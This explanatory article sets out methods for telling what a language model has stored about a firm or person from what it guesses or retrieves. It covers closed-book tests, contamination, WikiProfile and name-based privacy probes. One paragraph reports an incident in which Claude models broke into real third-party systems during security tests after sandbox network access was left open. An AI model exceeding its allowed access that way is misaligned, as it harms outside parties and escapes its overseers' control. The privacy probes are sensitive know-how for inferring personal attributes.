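# Telling what a language model knows about an entity from what it can look up

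## Where a correct answer about an entity can come from

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding a piece. Its developer trains it by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts a very large collection of text well. People ask these models about particular firms, people and events, and developers have connected many of the models to web search. An evaluator can usually tell whether an answer is right. It is harder to find out where a right answer came from, which for some purposes matters more than how many answers are right.

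Suppose a small firm called Halvorsen Marine Pumps, invented for this example, makes pumps for ships. An evaluator asks a model which country the firm's head office is in, and the model correctly answers Norway. The firm is the target entity, meaning the person, organisation, product, place or event that the test asks about. The model could have reached its answer in at least four ways.

The model may have learned the fact in training, from text such as the firm's website or a trade directory. This is parametric knowledge, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights with no outside source supplying the answer. The model may instead have guessed, with nothing about the firm in its weights. Halvorsen is a Norwegian surname and Norway has a large shipping industry, so "Norway" is a good guess for anyone who has never heard of the company. Guesses can also rest on base rates, meaning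 how common each answer is among firms in general. For this reason, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, avoids yes/no answers in its test of stored knowledge. The answer may also have already been in the text given to the model, supplied by the developer, the user or a memory feature. Finally, the model may have just run a web search and read the firm's contact page.

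The routes can also combine. A model may guess Norway, search for "Halvorsen pumps Norway" and find a page that confirms the guess.

### How a fact gets into the weights

A model learns facts by predicting text, not by having them entered one by one. During training, it predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts its weights slightly to make the true continuation more probable. If enough passages place Halvorsen Marine Pumps in Norway, these adjustments add up, and the model will tend to name Norway when completing a sentence about where the firm is based.

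Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe a language model's factual knowledge as distributed across billions of opaque parameters, which makes any single fact hard to inspect or verify. Researchers have some idea where facts are stored. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) reviews work on the components that take part in retrieving a fact, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that factual associations appear to sit in one type of layer, the multilayer perceptron. But *From Parameters to Answers* finds no unified account of how a network turns stored knowledge into an answer, layer by layer. In practice, an evaluator mostly has to infer what the weights hold from what the model writes.

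*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it correctly. But frequency is a less reliable predictor for any single fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a small model every 20,000 training steps and found that it learned and forgot facts throughout training. It forgot some that occurred more than a thousand times and learned others that occurred ten times or fewer. So a wrong answer does not prove that the fact was missing from the training data.

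Companies show the same pattern. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked several models for the annual revenue of 17,621 firms listed in the United States, about 197,000 questions in all, and counted a figure within 10% of the truth as correct. Llama-3-70B-Chat, an older model, was right for 54% of the firms when asked about 2017 and for 6% when asked about 1995. A tenfold larger market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2, so the model was more likely to give a number for a large firm, whether or not the number was right. A confident figure is therefore weak evidence of a stored fact, and the weights are least likely to hold that fact for a little-known firm.

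A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, the training data contains little or nothing. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, separately from a "training data cutoff". The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1 but differ for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The page gives Haiku 4.5 a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its training data ends in July 2025. If Halvorsen moved its head office in April 2025, Haiku 4.5 may or may not have learned the new address, and an outsider cannot look up whether the training data included it. Anthropic describes the training data of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, only as a proprietary mix of public internet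 text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data. An evaluator who wants a fact that the model cannot have learned should choose one from after the later of the two dates, with some margin.

### Text that arrives during the test

In an ordinary test, the model's weights stay fixed. Any other information available to it is text in its context, the running document that it continues. The user's question is usually a small part of that document.

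Chat products typically begin a conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions and facts from the developer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt. According to the passage, Anthropic released two other models on June 9, 2026, suspended access to them three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, and Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Opus 5's reliable knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so if someone asks about the suspension in the chat app with search off, a correct answer can come from the system prompt rather than from the weights or the web.

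The model may fail to answer the same question correctly when a developer sends it through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates to the app's prompt don't apply there. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model with search off and reach opposite conclusions about what it has learned. They can't always read the prompt to find out why, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats without web search, and doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on.

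Memory features add text to the model's context that the evaluator may have written. The April 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists searching past chats and generating memory from chat history as separate settings, alongside web search. If an evaluator asks about Halvorsen on Monday and corrects the reply, the model may repeat the correction on Tuesday. In *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, a dissertation on testing models that search, Dammu (2026) notes that a system may look more capable merely because it has accumulated useful context.

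Search results also reach the model through its context. Retrieval means fetching text during the test, by web search or from a document collection, and giving it to the model. In the search test that Cheng and colleagues built, every model gets the same description of a search tool. To search, a model writes a request with search terms. Software outside the model sends the request to a search engine, Brave Search, and appends the results to the context. The model then continues writing from that context and can search again. The fifteen models averaged between three and five searches per question.

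When a model searches, its weights still shape the search terms and how it reads the results, and they can supply the answer if the results are useless. An answer given after a search may therefore not have come from the search, even if it includes a link.

### Three quantities

An evaluator may want to measure what knowledge is stored in the model's weights, what the whole system can find out, or how much search adds, but a single score cannot measure all three.

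A privacy audit needs to measure what the model's weights hold. Suppose that a private person wants to know whether a model has stored her home address. Taking down the web page that lists it will change what a search returns but not the weights of a finished model, so the auditor needs to examine the model without the web. The usual method is a closed-book test, in which the model answers with all retrieval switched off. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the first systematic study of this kind was *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which tested early models such as BERT for facts that they could supply without further training. With fixed questions, the auditor has to guess in advance what the model might hold. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead prompt models with requests such as "Tell me everything you know about" a named person, for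 10,000 entities, and check the resulting statements against reference texts. They call what they measure stated knowledge, which is apt because a fact that the model leaves out may still be in the weights.

A test of a deployed product should measure what the whole system can find out. A customer who asks a shopping assistant about a pump maker gets the combined result of the model's weights, the system prompt, any stored memory and the search engine, so the test should leave all of them in place. Cheng and colleagues had a different aim and gave every model the same search engine, because results depend heavily on the tool. This makes the models comparable, but a score doesn't describe any product that uses a different engine.

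How much search adds is the quantity for a test of search skill. Dammu computes it as a difference, for the same model and the same questions:

search gain = accuracy with retrieval − accuracy without retrieval

Retrieval can lower a model's accuracy. In a pilot on 200 questions, *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B answered 19.5% correctly without retrieval and between 5.5% and 12% with it, depending on the retrieval method. A model that already answers most of the questions correctly from its weights has little room to improve, however well it searches.

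Retrieval can improve a model's answers even when the model saw the retrieved text in training, so a positive gain doesn't prove that the facts were new to it. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained their own models, so they knew which texts each had seen, and then let the models retrieve either unseen documents or documents from their own training data. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving familiar text preserved 72–92% of the gain from unseen text. They measured the gain in perplexity, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and their models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, a page in the context could plausibly help a model of any size produce a fact it had learned too weakly to recall unaided.

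The subtraction also works only when both scores come from the same set of questions. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on their closed-book test and 73.2% on their search test, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The differences of about 43 and 7 points don't measure gains from search, because the two tests use different questions, which the designers chose on nearly opposite principles.

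### Two meanings of leakage

Those opposite principles show why the word "leakage" is confusing. Training-data leakage occurs when training data contains facts or test answers that the evaluator assumes the model has not seen. Whether a fact has leaked therefore depends on that assumption, which in turn depends on the question the evaluator wants to answer.

For the closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues wanted facts that were in the training data, since a model can't have retained a fact that was not. They therefore kept only questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia, which researchers widely assume every developer trains on. For the search test, they wanted facts absent from the training data, because they say only those would guarantee that a model has to search. They could not arrange this across models with different data and cutoffs, so they favoured obscure entities and questions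 that chain several facts together, and dropped every question that one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered correctly without search.

Yet almost two thirds of the remaining search questions were built from Wikipedia. If a model remembers a Wikipedia line about Halvorsen's founder, that is the kind of knowledge the closed-book test is meant to measure, but in the search test it makes it harder to tell whether the model found the answer by searching. The filter only partly reduces this problem. Gemini 3 Pro scored more than twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the closed-book test, so its weights may well hold answers that the filter missed, and some of its correct answers on the search test may not have come from searching.

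Memorised test answers spoil both tests. Contamination here means that the test's own questions or answers have reached the system, either through training or through retrieval during the test, which is called search-time contamination. To estimate contamination through training, Dammu compared five public question sets with C4, a large public collection of web text, and looked for long matching strings of words. Between 3.9% and 11.5% of the questions had a match, or between 2.6% and 5.0% when the answer had to be present too. Dammu regards these rates as lower bounds because C4 is only a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of commercial models, and string matching misses paraphrases. A match shows that a model could have seen the item, but not whether it memorised it.

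One of Dammu's examples shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. The question is which war was the shortest in history, the answer is the Anglo-Zanzibar War, and the source of the contamination is an article in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That article is a problem for a test of search or fresh reasoning. But a model that learned the fact there has passed a test of knowledge fairly, because an encyclopedia is an ordinary place to learn it. A page that reprints the test question with its answer key would be contamination under either meaning.

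Switching search off removes only one of the four possible sources of the answer "Norway", leaving the name, the prompt and the weights, which may hold test answers learned in training. A model that has memorised an answer key will score well in a closed-book test, and the evaluator may credit it with knowledge of the entity when it has only learned to answer one particular question. Rewording the questions partly checks for this, and Dammu cites work in which even simple paraphrases lowered scores. Keeping the questions secret is a stronger safeguard. Cheng and colleagues withhold half of their closed-book questions and have the platform Kaggle run every evaluation. Secret questions can still leak, though. According to Anthropic, the training data for Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback, bug reports and people who have permitted its use in training, so an evaluator who tries out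 secret questions in an ordinary chat account may be adding them to the next model's training data.

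## Tests with search switched off

In a closed-book test, the question should be the only part of the model's input that contains information about the target entity. Evaluators run these tests for privacy audits and to measure how many questions a model can answer from its weights in a search test such as BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research problems. A chat app may add a system prompt and stored memories even with search off, so an evaluator who wants to control the whole context has to write the full request and send it directly to the model.

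### Setting up the test

Evaluators can usually switch search off by using an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. The evaluator sends each question about Halvorsen in a new request, with their own short system prompt and no tools. If nothing carries over from earlier requests, the model can't repeat a correction made in one of them.

Whether search is on by default depends on the interface, even within one company. In OpenAI's Responses API, a model can search the web only if the request lists web search among its tools, and the model then chooses whether to search. Microsoft describes the same arrangement for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. In OpenAI's older Chat Completions API, the company's special search model always searches the web before it answers.

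Leaving the search tool attached and hoping the model won't use it is a mistake. OpenAI says a model with search enabled typically searches when a question goes beyond its training cutoff. The evaluator would get a mixture of searched and unsearched answers, and the model would probably have searched for exactly the facts missing from its weights.

OpenAI's search tool still works when a developer sets "external_web_access" to false. The setting stops the tool from fetching live pages, but the tool still returns cached or indexed ones, so a model can find Halvorsen's head office in a cached copy of its contact page. An earlier version of the tool fetches live pages even when the setting is false.

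Even with search switched off, a model that can run code may be able to download web pages, so the code should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with its network connection blocked. The evaluator should test the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, and a fourth later, in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The prompts described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

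Finally, the evaluator needs a log to confirm that the model didn't search. OpenAI's Responses API returns a record each time a model searches, opens a page or looks for text within a page, so a closed-book run should contain no such records. An answer without links is weaker evidence, because a model often consults more pages than it cites. The API's records don't cover code that the evaluator runs elsewhere, so that code needs its own network log.

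The model's own account of what it did can't replace these logs. Many recent models generate reasoning, usually called thinking, before they answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that this text often contained plans to search even though they had disabled search. When they asked Gemini-2.5-Flash in what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model restated the question, planned a search and gave the correct year, 2018. Someone reading only the transcript could easily have concluded that the model had looked up the answer.

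### Encoding and recall

Even with search reliably off, a model that answers wrongly may lack the fact, or it may have the fact stored and fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test called WikiProfile to separate these cases. They used the models' answers to infer whether a fact was encoded (stored in the weights) and whether the model could recall it (produce it when asked in ordinary ways).

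WikiProfile consists of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. The researchers built it mostly with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The model read the opening paragraphs of 10,000 pages and picked out names, dates and other items that a reader could not easily guess from the preceding text. Its instructions exclude the country in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", because a reader can work it out from the city. The model then wrote the questions and used Google Search to check that each had only one answer. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions failed.

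Two of the ten questions resemble the text a model trains on. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage, which is cut off just before the answer. The other gives the same passage but ends with a question, because a model trained as an assistant may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact. Four more are ordinary questions with no passage. Two are direct questions, whose answer is the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and two are reverse questions, whose answer is the item that comes first. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

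The researchers put every question to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off. A grading model marked the answers, and each question received a grade:

grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A question passes if its grade is above 0.5, so five right answers and three wrong ones are enough. Two rules then classify each fact:

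- A model encodes a fact if at least one of the two training-like prompts passes.
- A model knows a fact if all four ordinary questions pass.

The first rule is lenient because reproducing a fact in any setting is evidence that the model has stored it. The second is strict because a model that knows a fact should be able to give it however someone asks. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding with thinking off, since a model could otherwise work out a fact it had not stored. They test knowledge with thinking both on and off.

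One of their example facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The researchers call the five possible outcomes knowledge profiles.

A model has an encoding failure if it can't complete a passage about the band's early days with "the Boardwalk", can't answer when the passage ends in a question, and fails the ordinary questions too. If it completes the passage but names the wrong band when asked who first played at the club, even with thinking on, it has stored the fact but has a recall failure. If it fails that reverse question with thinking off but passes all four tests with thinking on, its profile is recall with thinking. If it passes all four with thinking off, its profile is direct recall.

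The fifth profile, inference without encoding, covers a model that fails both passages but passes all four questions with thinking on. It might have stored only that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and inferred the answer from those two facts. The researchers note that such a model may also have stored the fact itself in a way that their two prompts didn't detect.

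### How much the models failed to recall

The table gives the share of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested and for Gemma 3 1B, a very small one.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6% | 4.0% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
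| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9% | 21.5% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either | 72.2% | 61.6% | 0.9% |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but both models could not directly recall some of the facts they had encoded. These made up 25.8% of all the facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. Thinking recovered 58% of them for Gemini-3-Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65%.

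The published summaries round the same results differently. The share of facts not recalled without thinking ranged from 25.8% to 33.7%, which the paper's introduction rounds down to 25–33%. Its results section rounds to the nearest whole number, giving 26–34%, as does *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), an August post on Google's research blog. The paper's abstract gives the number of answers as "4 million" and the post gives about 4.5 million, but both are rounded from 4.47 million (13 models × 2 thinking settings × 2,150 facts × 10 questions × 8 answers).

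Calderon and Yona write that the two models still fail on 11–12% of facts with thinking, but this counts only facts that the models had encoded. Including facts they had not encoded, the failure rate is about 12% for Gemini-3-Pro and 16% for GPT-5. The rate would be slightly higher for someone who only runs a model with thinking on, because these figures count a fact as known if the model passed in either setting, and the models failed with thinking on some facts that they knew without it.

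The two sources also differ on how often thinking helped with facts that a model had not encoded. The post gives 5–15% and the paper's main text gives 5–20%. The wider range fits the detailed results better, since GPT-5-mini got 19% of such facts right with thinking.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rules. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two prompts, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six would encode 99% of facts and know 66%, even if it recalled facts as well as it stored them. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so this overstates the effect. Still, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it encoded and all four questions for only about 65%, so roughly half of its recall failures disappear if the reverse questions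 don't count. The rest are harder to attribute to the scoring rules, because the direct questions ask for the same answer as the training-like prompts and differ mainly in leaving out the passage.

### What a failed question shows

With thinking turned off, GPT-5 failed at least one of the four ordinary questions for 38% of the facts. By the encoding rule, only about one in eight of those facts was missing from its weights, compared with about six in seven of the facts that Gemma 3 1B failed on. A large model that gets a Wikipedia fact wrong has therefore probably stored it, while a small model probably has not.

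One failed question is poor evidence that a large model lacks a piece of information. Suppose an auditor asks a model for a private person's home address and gets the wrong street. Another user might still get the model to link the person to the right address by asking who lives there, turning thinking on, or pasting in the start of the web page that lists it.

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, but reversing it mattered more. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, nine percentage points lower than for direct questions, and thinking cut the difference to two points. A model trained on "A is B" often can't supply A when given B, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. On the multiple-choice versions, however, GPT-5 scored 91% on reverse questions and 86% on direct ones.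 Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the link in both directions but has trouble producing it in one. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice question also lets a model rule out wrong options, so recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

Recall also drops more than encoding for little-known subjects. GPT-5 encoded 98% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 91% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 78% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 53% from the least-viewed. An evaluator who asks one plain question about each entity will therefore tend to underestimate how much a model has stored about obscure ones.

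The auditor should ask several direct and reverse questions, repeat each one, and run them with thinking on and off. The auditor should also prompt the model with a passage cut off just before the fact. This passage has to come from a text the model may have learned the fact from, which for a firm like Halvorsen could be its own website or a trade directory. Profiling a leading model on all of WikiProfile cost about $500, so a similar test of one entity should be cheap.

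Even if every prompt fails, the fact may still be in the weights. Earlier work cited by Gekhman and colleagues found that models had encoded some facts they did not produce even after large-scale repeated sampling. Some failures may also be due to errors in the test. Calderon and colleagues checked 50 facts on which three out of four leading models had given wrong answers, and found errors in three of the facts.

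### Clues in the passage

A passage that helps a model recall a fact can also help it guess. WikiProfile's passages have a median length of 100 words. One introduces Love and Money as a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985, names the three founders who came from an earlier group, Friends Again, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A model might have learned elsewhere that Paterson played bass in Glasgow with one of those founders. It could then guess his name without having stored the fact that he was Love and Money's bassist, and WikiProfile would count that fact as encoded.

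The passages don't reveal the answers to every model, since Gemma 3 1B was given the same ones and encoded only 14% of the facts. But a larger model has more background knowledge to guess with, so its 95–98% could include more lucky guesses. Testing models on facts from after their knowledge cutoff would help check this, because they could only get those right by guessing. WikiProfile contains some recent facts, such as which museum received a fossil called Apex on loan in December 2024, but Calderon and colleagues don't report a guessing rate based on them.

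The choice of Wikipedia also limits the results. Even its least-viewed pages describe subjects that someone considered worth an article, and WikiProfile draws on their opening paragraphs, which usually hold the most widely repeated facts. The filtering also favours facts that Google Search can confirm. Most small firms and private people have no article. Encoding was 8 points lower for unpopular pages than for popular ones in GPT-5, and 14 points lower in the later GPT-5.2. It may well fall further for subjects outside Wikipedia, so the 95–98% figure is weak evidence about Halvorsen. If a firm appears on only a handful of web pages, a reasonable explanation for a wrong answer is still that the model never learned the fact.

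### Thinking can recall or infer

Turning thinking on helps a model recall what it has stored, but it also lets the model work out an answer. To find out which of these explains why thinking improves answers, Gekhman and colleagues put 2,000 short factual questions to three models whose thinking they could switch on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, every model was more likely to give at least one right answer. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the gain did not mainly come from breaking questions into steps.

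One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less. The filler contains no information about the question, so the extra computation must have helped the model use what was already in its weights.

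In a second experiment, the researchers collected the related facts that the model had written while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. These facts helped more than filler text of similar length. For example, the model correctly named Birendra as the tenth king of Nepal only after receiving a list of the earlier kings. The list may have worked as a reminder, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers, so it is hard to tell recall from inference here.

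The danger is plainer for Halvorsen, because a model could infer "Norway" from the surname while thinking, with no stored fact about the firm. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with thinking off, which limits this problem but does not remove it from their other results. If a model has encoded a fact but reaches it by inference, they count it as recall with thinking. Their main evidence for recall is that thinking helped models recover far more encoded facts than unencoded ones. They accept that inference could produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

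Repeated sampling can also give a model credit for guessing. A model that picks at random among the five Nordic countries will name Norway at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk in one of their two question sets by choosing question types with many possible answers. WikiProfile's majority rule also helps, because a model that guesses right one time in five will rarely be right in more than half of its answers.

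Keeping thinking off would avoid some of these problems but would underestimate what a model can recall. Default settings may underestimate it even with thinking on. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that adding a simple instruction to think step by step significantly improved recall in models already trained to reason, but not their mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that training on problems such as mathematics had not taught the models to reason well about their stored facts. A score from one default prompt is best read as a lower estimate of what the model can produce, and an evaluator should report results with thinking on and off separately.

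### Refusals

In a closed-book test, a model may decline to answer a question because it has no search tool, even if it has stored the answer. The grading instructions for WikiProfile include the sample reply "Without researching the web, I cannot answer this", which the grader must treat like "I don't know" and mark as neither right nor wrong.

Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of the grade. If a model answers a question correctly once and declines seven times, its grade is 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, and the question passes. If refusals counted as wrong answers, the grade would be 1 ÷ 8 and the question would fail. The choice matters little in WikiProfile, where replies that the grader could not mark as right or wrong were rare. The prompts told the models to respond only with the answer, which probably discouraged refusals. Other ways of handling these ungraded replies gave nearly the same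 results for the leading models.

How refusals are scored could matter a great deal in an audit of private people. A model trained to withhold home addresses may decline to give one that is in its weights. An auditor who scores that refusal as ignorance would wrongly reassure the person concerned. An auditor who drops refusals, as WikiProfile does, could end up judging the model on the one reply in eight where it gave an address. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals as three separate numbers is safer.

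The auditor can also tell the model that no search is available and ask for its best answer. That should reduce refusals, but it will also turn some honest "I don't know" answers into guesses. To interpret the results, the auditor needs to know how often a guess based only on the entity's name and the question would be right.

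## Audits of named people, with other names as controls

A model can often guess facts about a person correctly from their name alone, without knowing anything about the individual. This is name-cue inference. For example, a model with no information about Ingrid Halvorsen, an invented person, can still guess that she is a woman, speaks Norwegian and holds Norwegian citizenship. To find out what a model has stored about a person, an evaluator therefore also has to ask it the same questions about other names.

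### What a name gives away

Guessing from names was already a problem in LAMA, the question set behind *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

To measure the effect, they prompted BERT for the language or country that each part of a person's name suggested, and deleted a question if the right answer was among the top three predictions. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. A cruder filter removed questions whose answer appears in the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. With both filters in place, the smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The cruder filter accounted for about seven points of the nine-point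 drop, partly because the name filter covered only seven kinds of question.

Deleting guessable questions can also discard facts the model knows. A model may know that Marais spoke French, but the filter discards that question because the model could also have guessed the answer.

Newer models guess much better. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, on voter files from Florida and North Carolina. Using names, the models matched voters' self-reported race in up to 84.7% of cases, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses. Adding details such as party registration raised the figure to 86.7%. The samples were balanced across groups, so always naming the largest group would not have produced such a score. Most voters are private people,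 so the models are unlikely to have stored the race of so many of them.

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) found that language models beat classifiers trained specifically to choose among 99 nationalities. The language models' wrong answers often fell in the right region. For example, a model might wrongly identify Ingrid as Danish, but a test that asked only for her region would mark it right. A correct answer to a broader question is therefore weaker evidence that the model knows about the individual.

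### How WikiMem scores a fact

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) built WikiMem to identify which facts about a named person a model has stored. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact about a person as a property, such as native language, and a value, such as Norwegian. WikiMem covers 243 properties.

The method turns a fact into a sentence, such as "Ingrid Halvorsen's native language is Norwegian", and adds ten paraphrases. It then makes false versions by swapping in values that Wikidata lists for other people under the same property, such as Danish or Tamil. Staufer used 100 of these per property. The true and false values are the same type, so a model can't pick out the true one just by recognising that the sentence needs a language.

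Next, the evaluator measures how probable each version is under the model by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. If the value comes last, the words before it contribute the same amount to every version's total, so only the value affects the ranking.

A common value such as English would score well after almost any name. WikiMem therefore subtracts the score that the same value gets for an unnamed person:

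basic score = log P(value | named person) − log P(value | "This person")

This is a base-rate correction: it removes what the model would expect of anyone. It doesn't remove what the model expects of anyone called Ingrid Halvorsen. For that, Staufer adds a second correction, which calculates the basic score for several altered versions of the name and subtracts their average. This correction has a weight of 1, so the two "This person" terms cancel:

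final score = log P(value | named person) − average log P(value | altered names)

The final score therefore compares a name only with altered versions of itself. The numbers below are invented to show what each correction does.

| Value | log P after "Ingrid Halvorsen" | log P after "This person" | Average log P after altered names | Basic score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | −0.5 | −5.0 | −0.9 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
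| English | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Danish | −3.0 | −5.5 | −2.8 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

On the basic score, Norwegian looks strongly associated with Ingrid. The final score shows that most of this association came from the kind of name she has. But Norwegian still ranks first, and WikiMem counts a fact as memorised for a given wording if a true value ranks first. The model in this example could therefore pass without having any information about Ingrid herself.

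The remaining 0.4 could come from the way WikiMem alters names. For example, it changes "Jane Doe" to "Jane Eod", which keeps the woman's first name, or "Enaj Doe", which scrambles it. The altered names therefore suggest a sex or a country less clearly than the original does, and the correction is too small. For a famous person, the correction can instead be too large, because a model may treat the altered name as a misspelling of the real one and give the same answer. The method then subtracts real knowledge.

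Staufer tested 15 open models from four families, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, ranked a true value first for 38.8% of the statements about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Every model did better on the well-known people. The gap is better evidence of stored facts than either figure alone, because a model can also guess from the names of lesser-known people. The gap would mislead only if the well-known people happened to have names that made guessing easier.

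The rates depend heavily on how many of a fact's eleven wordings must succeed for the fact to count as memorised. If one is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate rises above 80% on every property for well-known people. The choice of properties also matters, because the study used occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, and a name offers clues to all of these except occupation.

### LMP2 and closed models

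WikiMem requires a model's probabilities for sentences the evaluator has written. Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide only generated text, sometimes with its probabilities. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the method to these models and built a browser tool around it called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe).

LMP2 gives the model a sentence whose last word is cut to two characters, such as "Ingrid Halvorsen's native language is no", and tells it to return the corrected last word. It repeats this with 20 random pairs of letters in place of "no", which it uses instead of false values. With five wordings and one true value, there are 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 prompts. The tool then ranks the answers, mainly by how often the model returned each one. It also reports a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is high when the answers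 concentrate on one value.

Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 50 attributes, using 100 famous people for each attribute and 100 invented names. They scored the answers about famous people with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the true values it finds.

| Model | Year of release | Mean F1, famous people |
|---|---|---|
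| Grok-3 | 2025 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command A | 2024–2025 | about 0.46 together |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | about 0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 2025 | 0.19 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 2024 | 0.16 |

The paper reports individual F1 scores for only four models. The two approximate figures come from its averages of 0.48 for the five larger models and 0.22 for the three smaller ones. All eight models are more than a year old, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

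Some of the errors come from strict marking. GPT-5 answered "Japan" for where the artist Hokusai lived, and was marked wrong because Wikidata lists Uraga, a place in Japan. Asking for a single word also truncates answers such as "New York".

The participants in the user studies were ordinary people. In the first study, 155 residents of the European Union answered questions about their expectations, and 60% said they would like to use such a tool. In the second, 303 residents entered their full names and each chose three attributes for GPT-4o to fill in. They judged 45% of its top answers correct.

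GPT-4o reached at least 60% on 11 attributes:

| Attribute | Correct | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | about 105 |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 61 |
| Native language | 77% | 56 |
| Eye colour | 72% | 54 |
| Hair colour | 72% | 43 |
| Facial hair | 71% | 14 |
| Awards received | 67% | 3 |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 30 |
| Country of citizenship | 62% | 28 |
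| Place of education | 60% | 10 |

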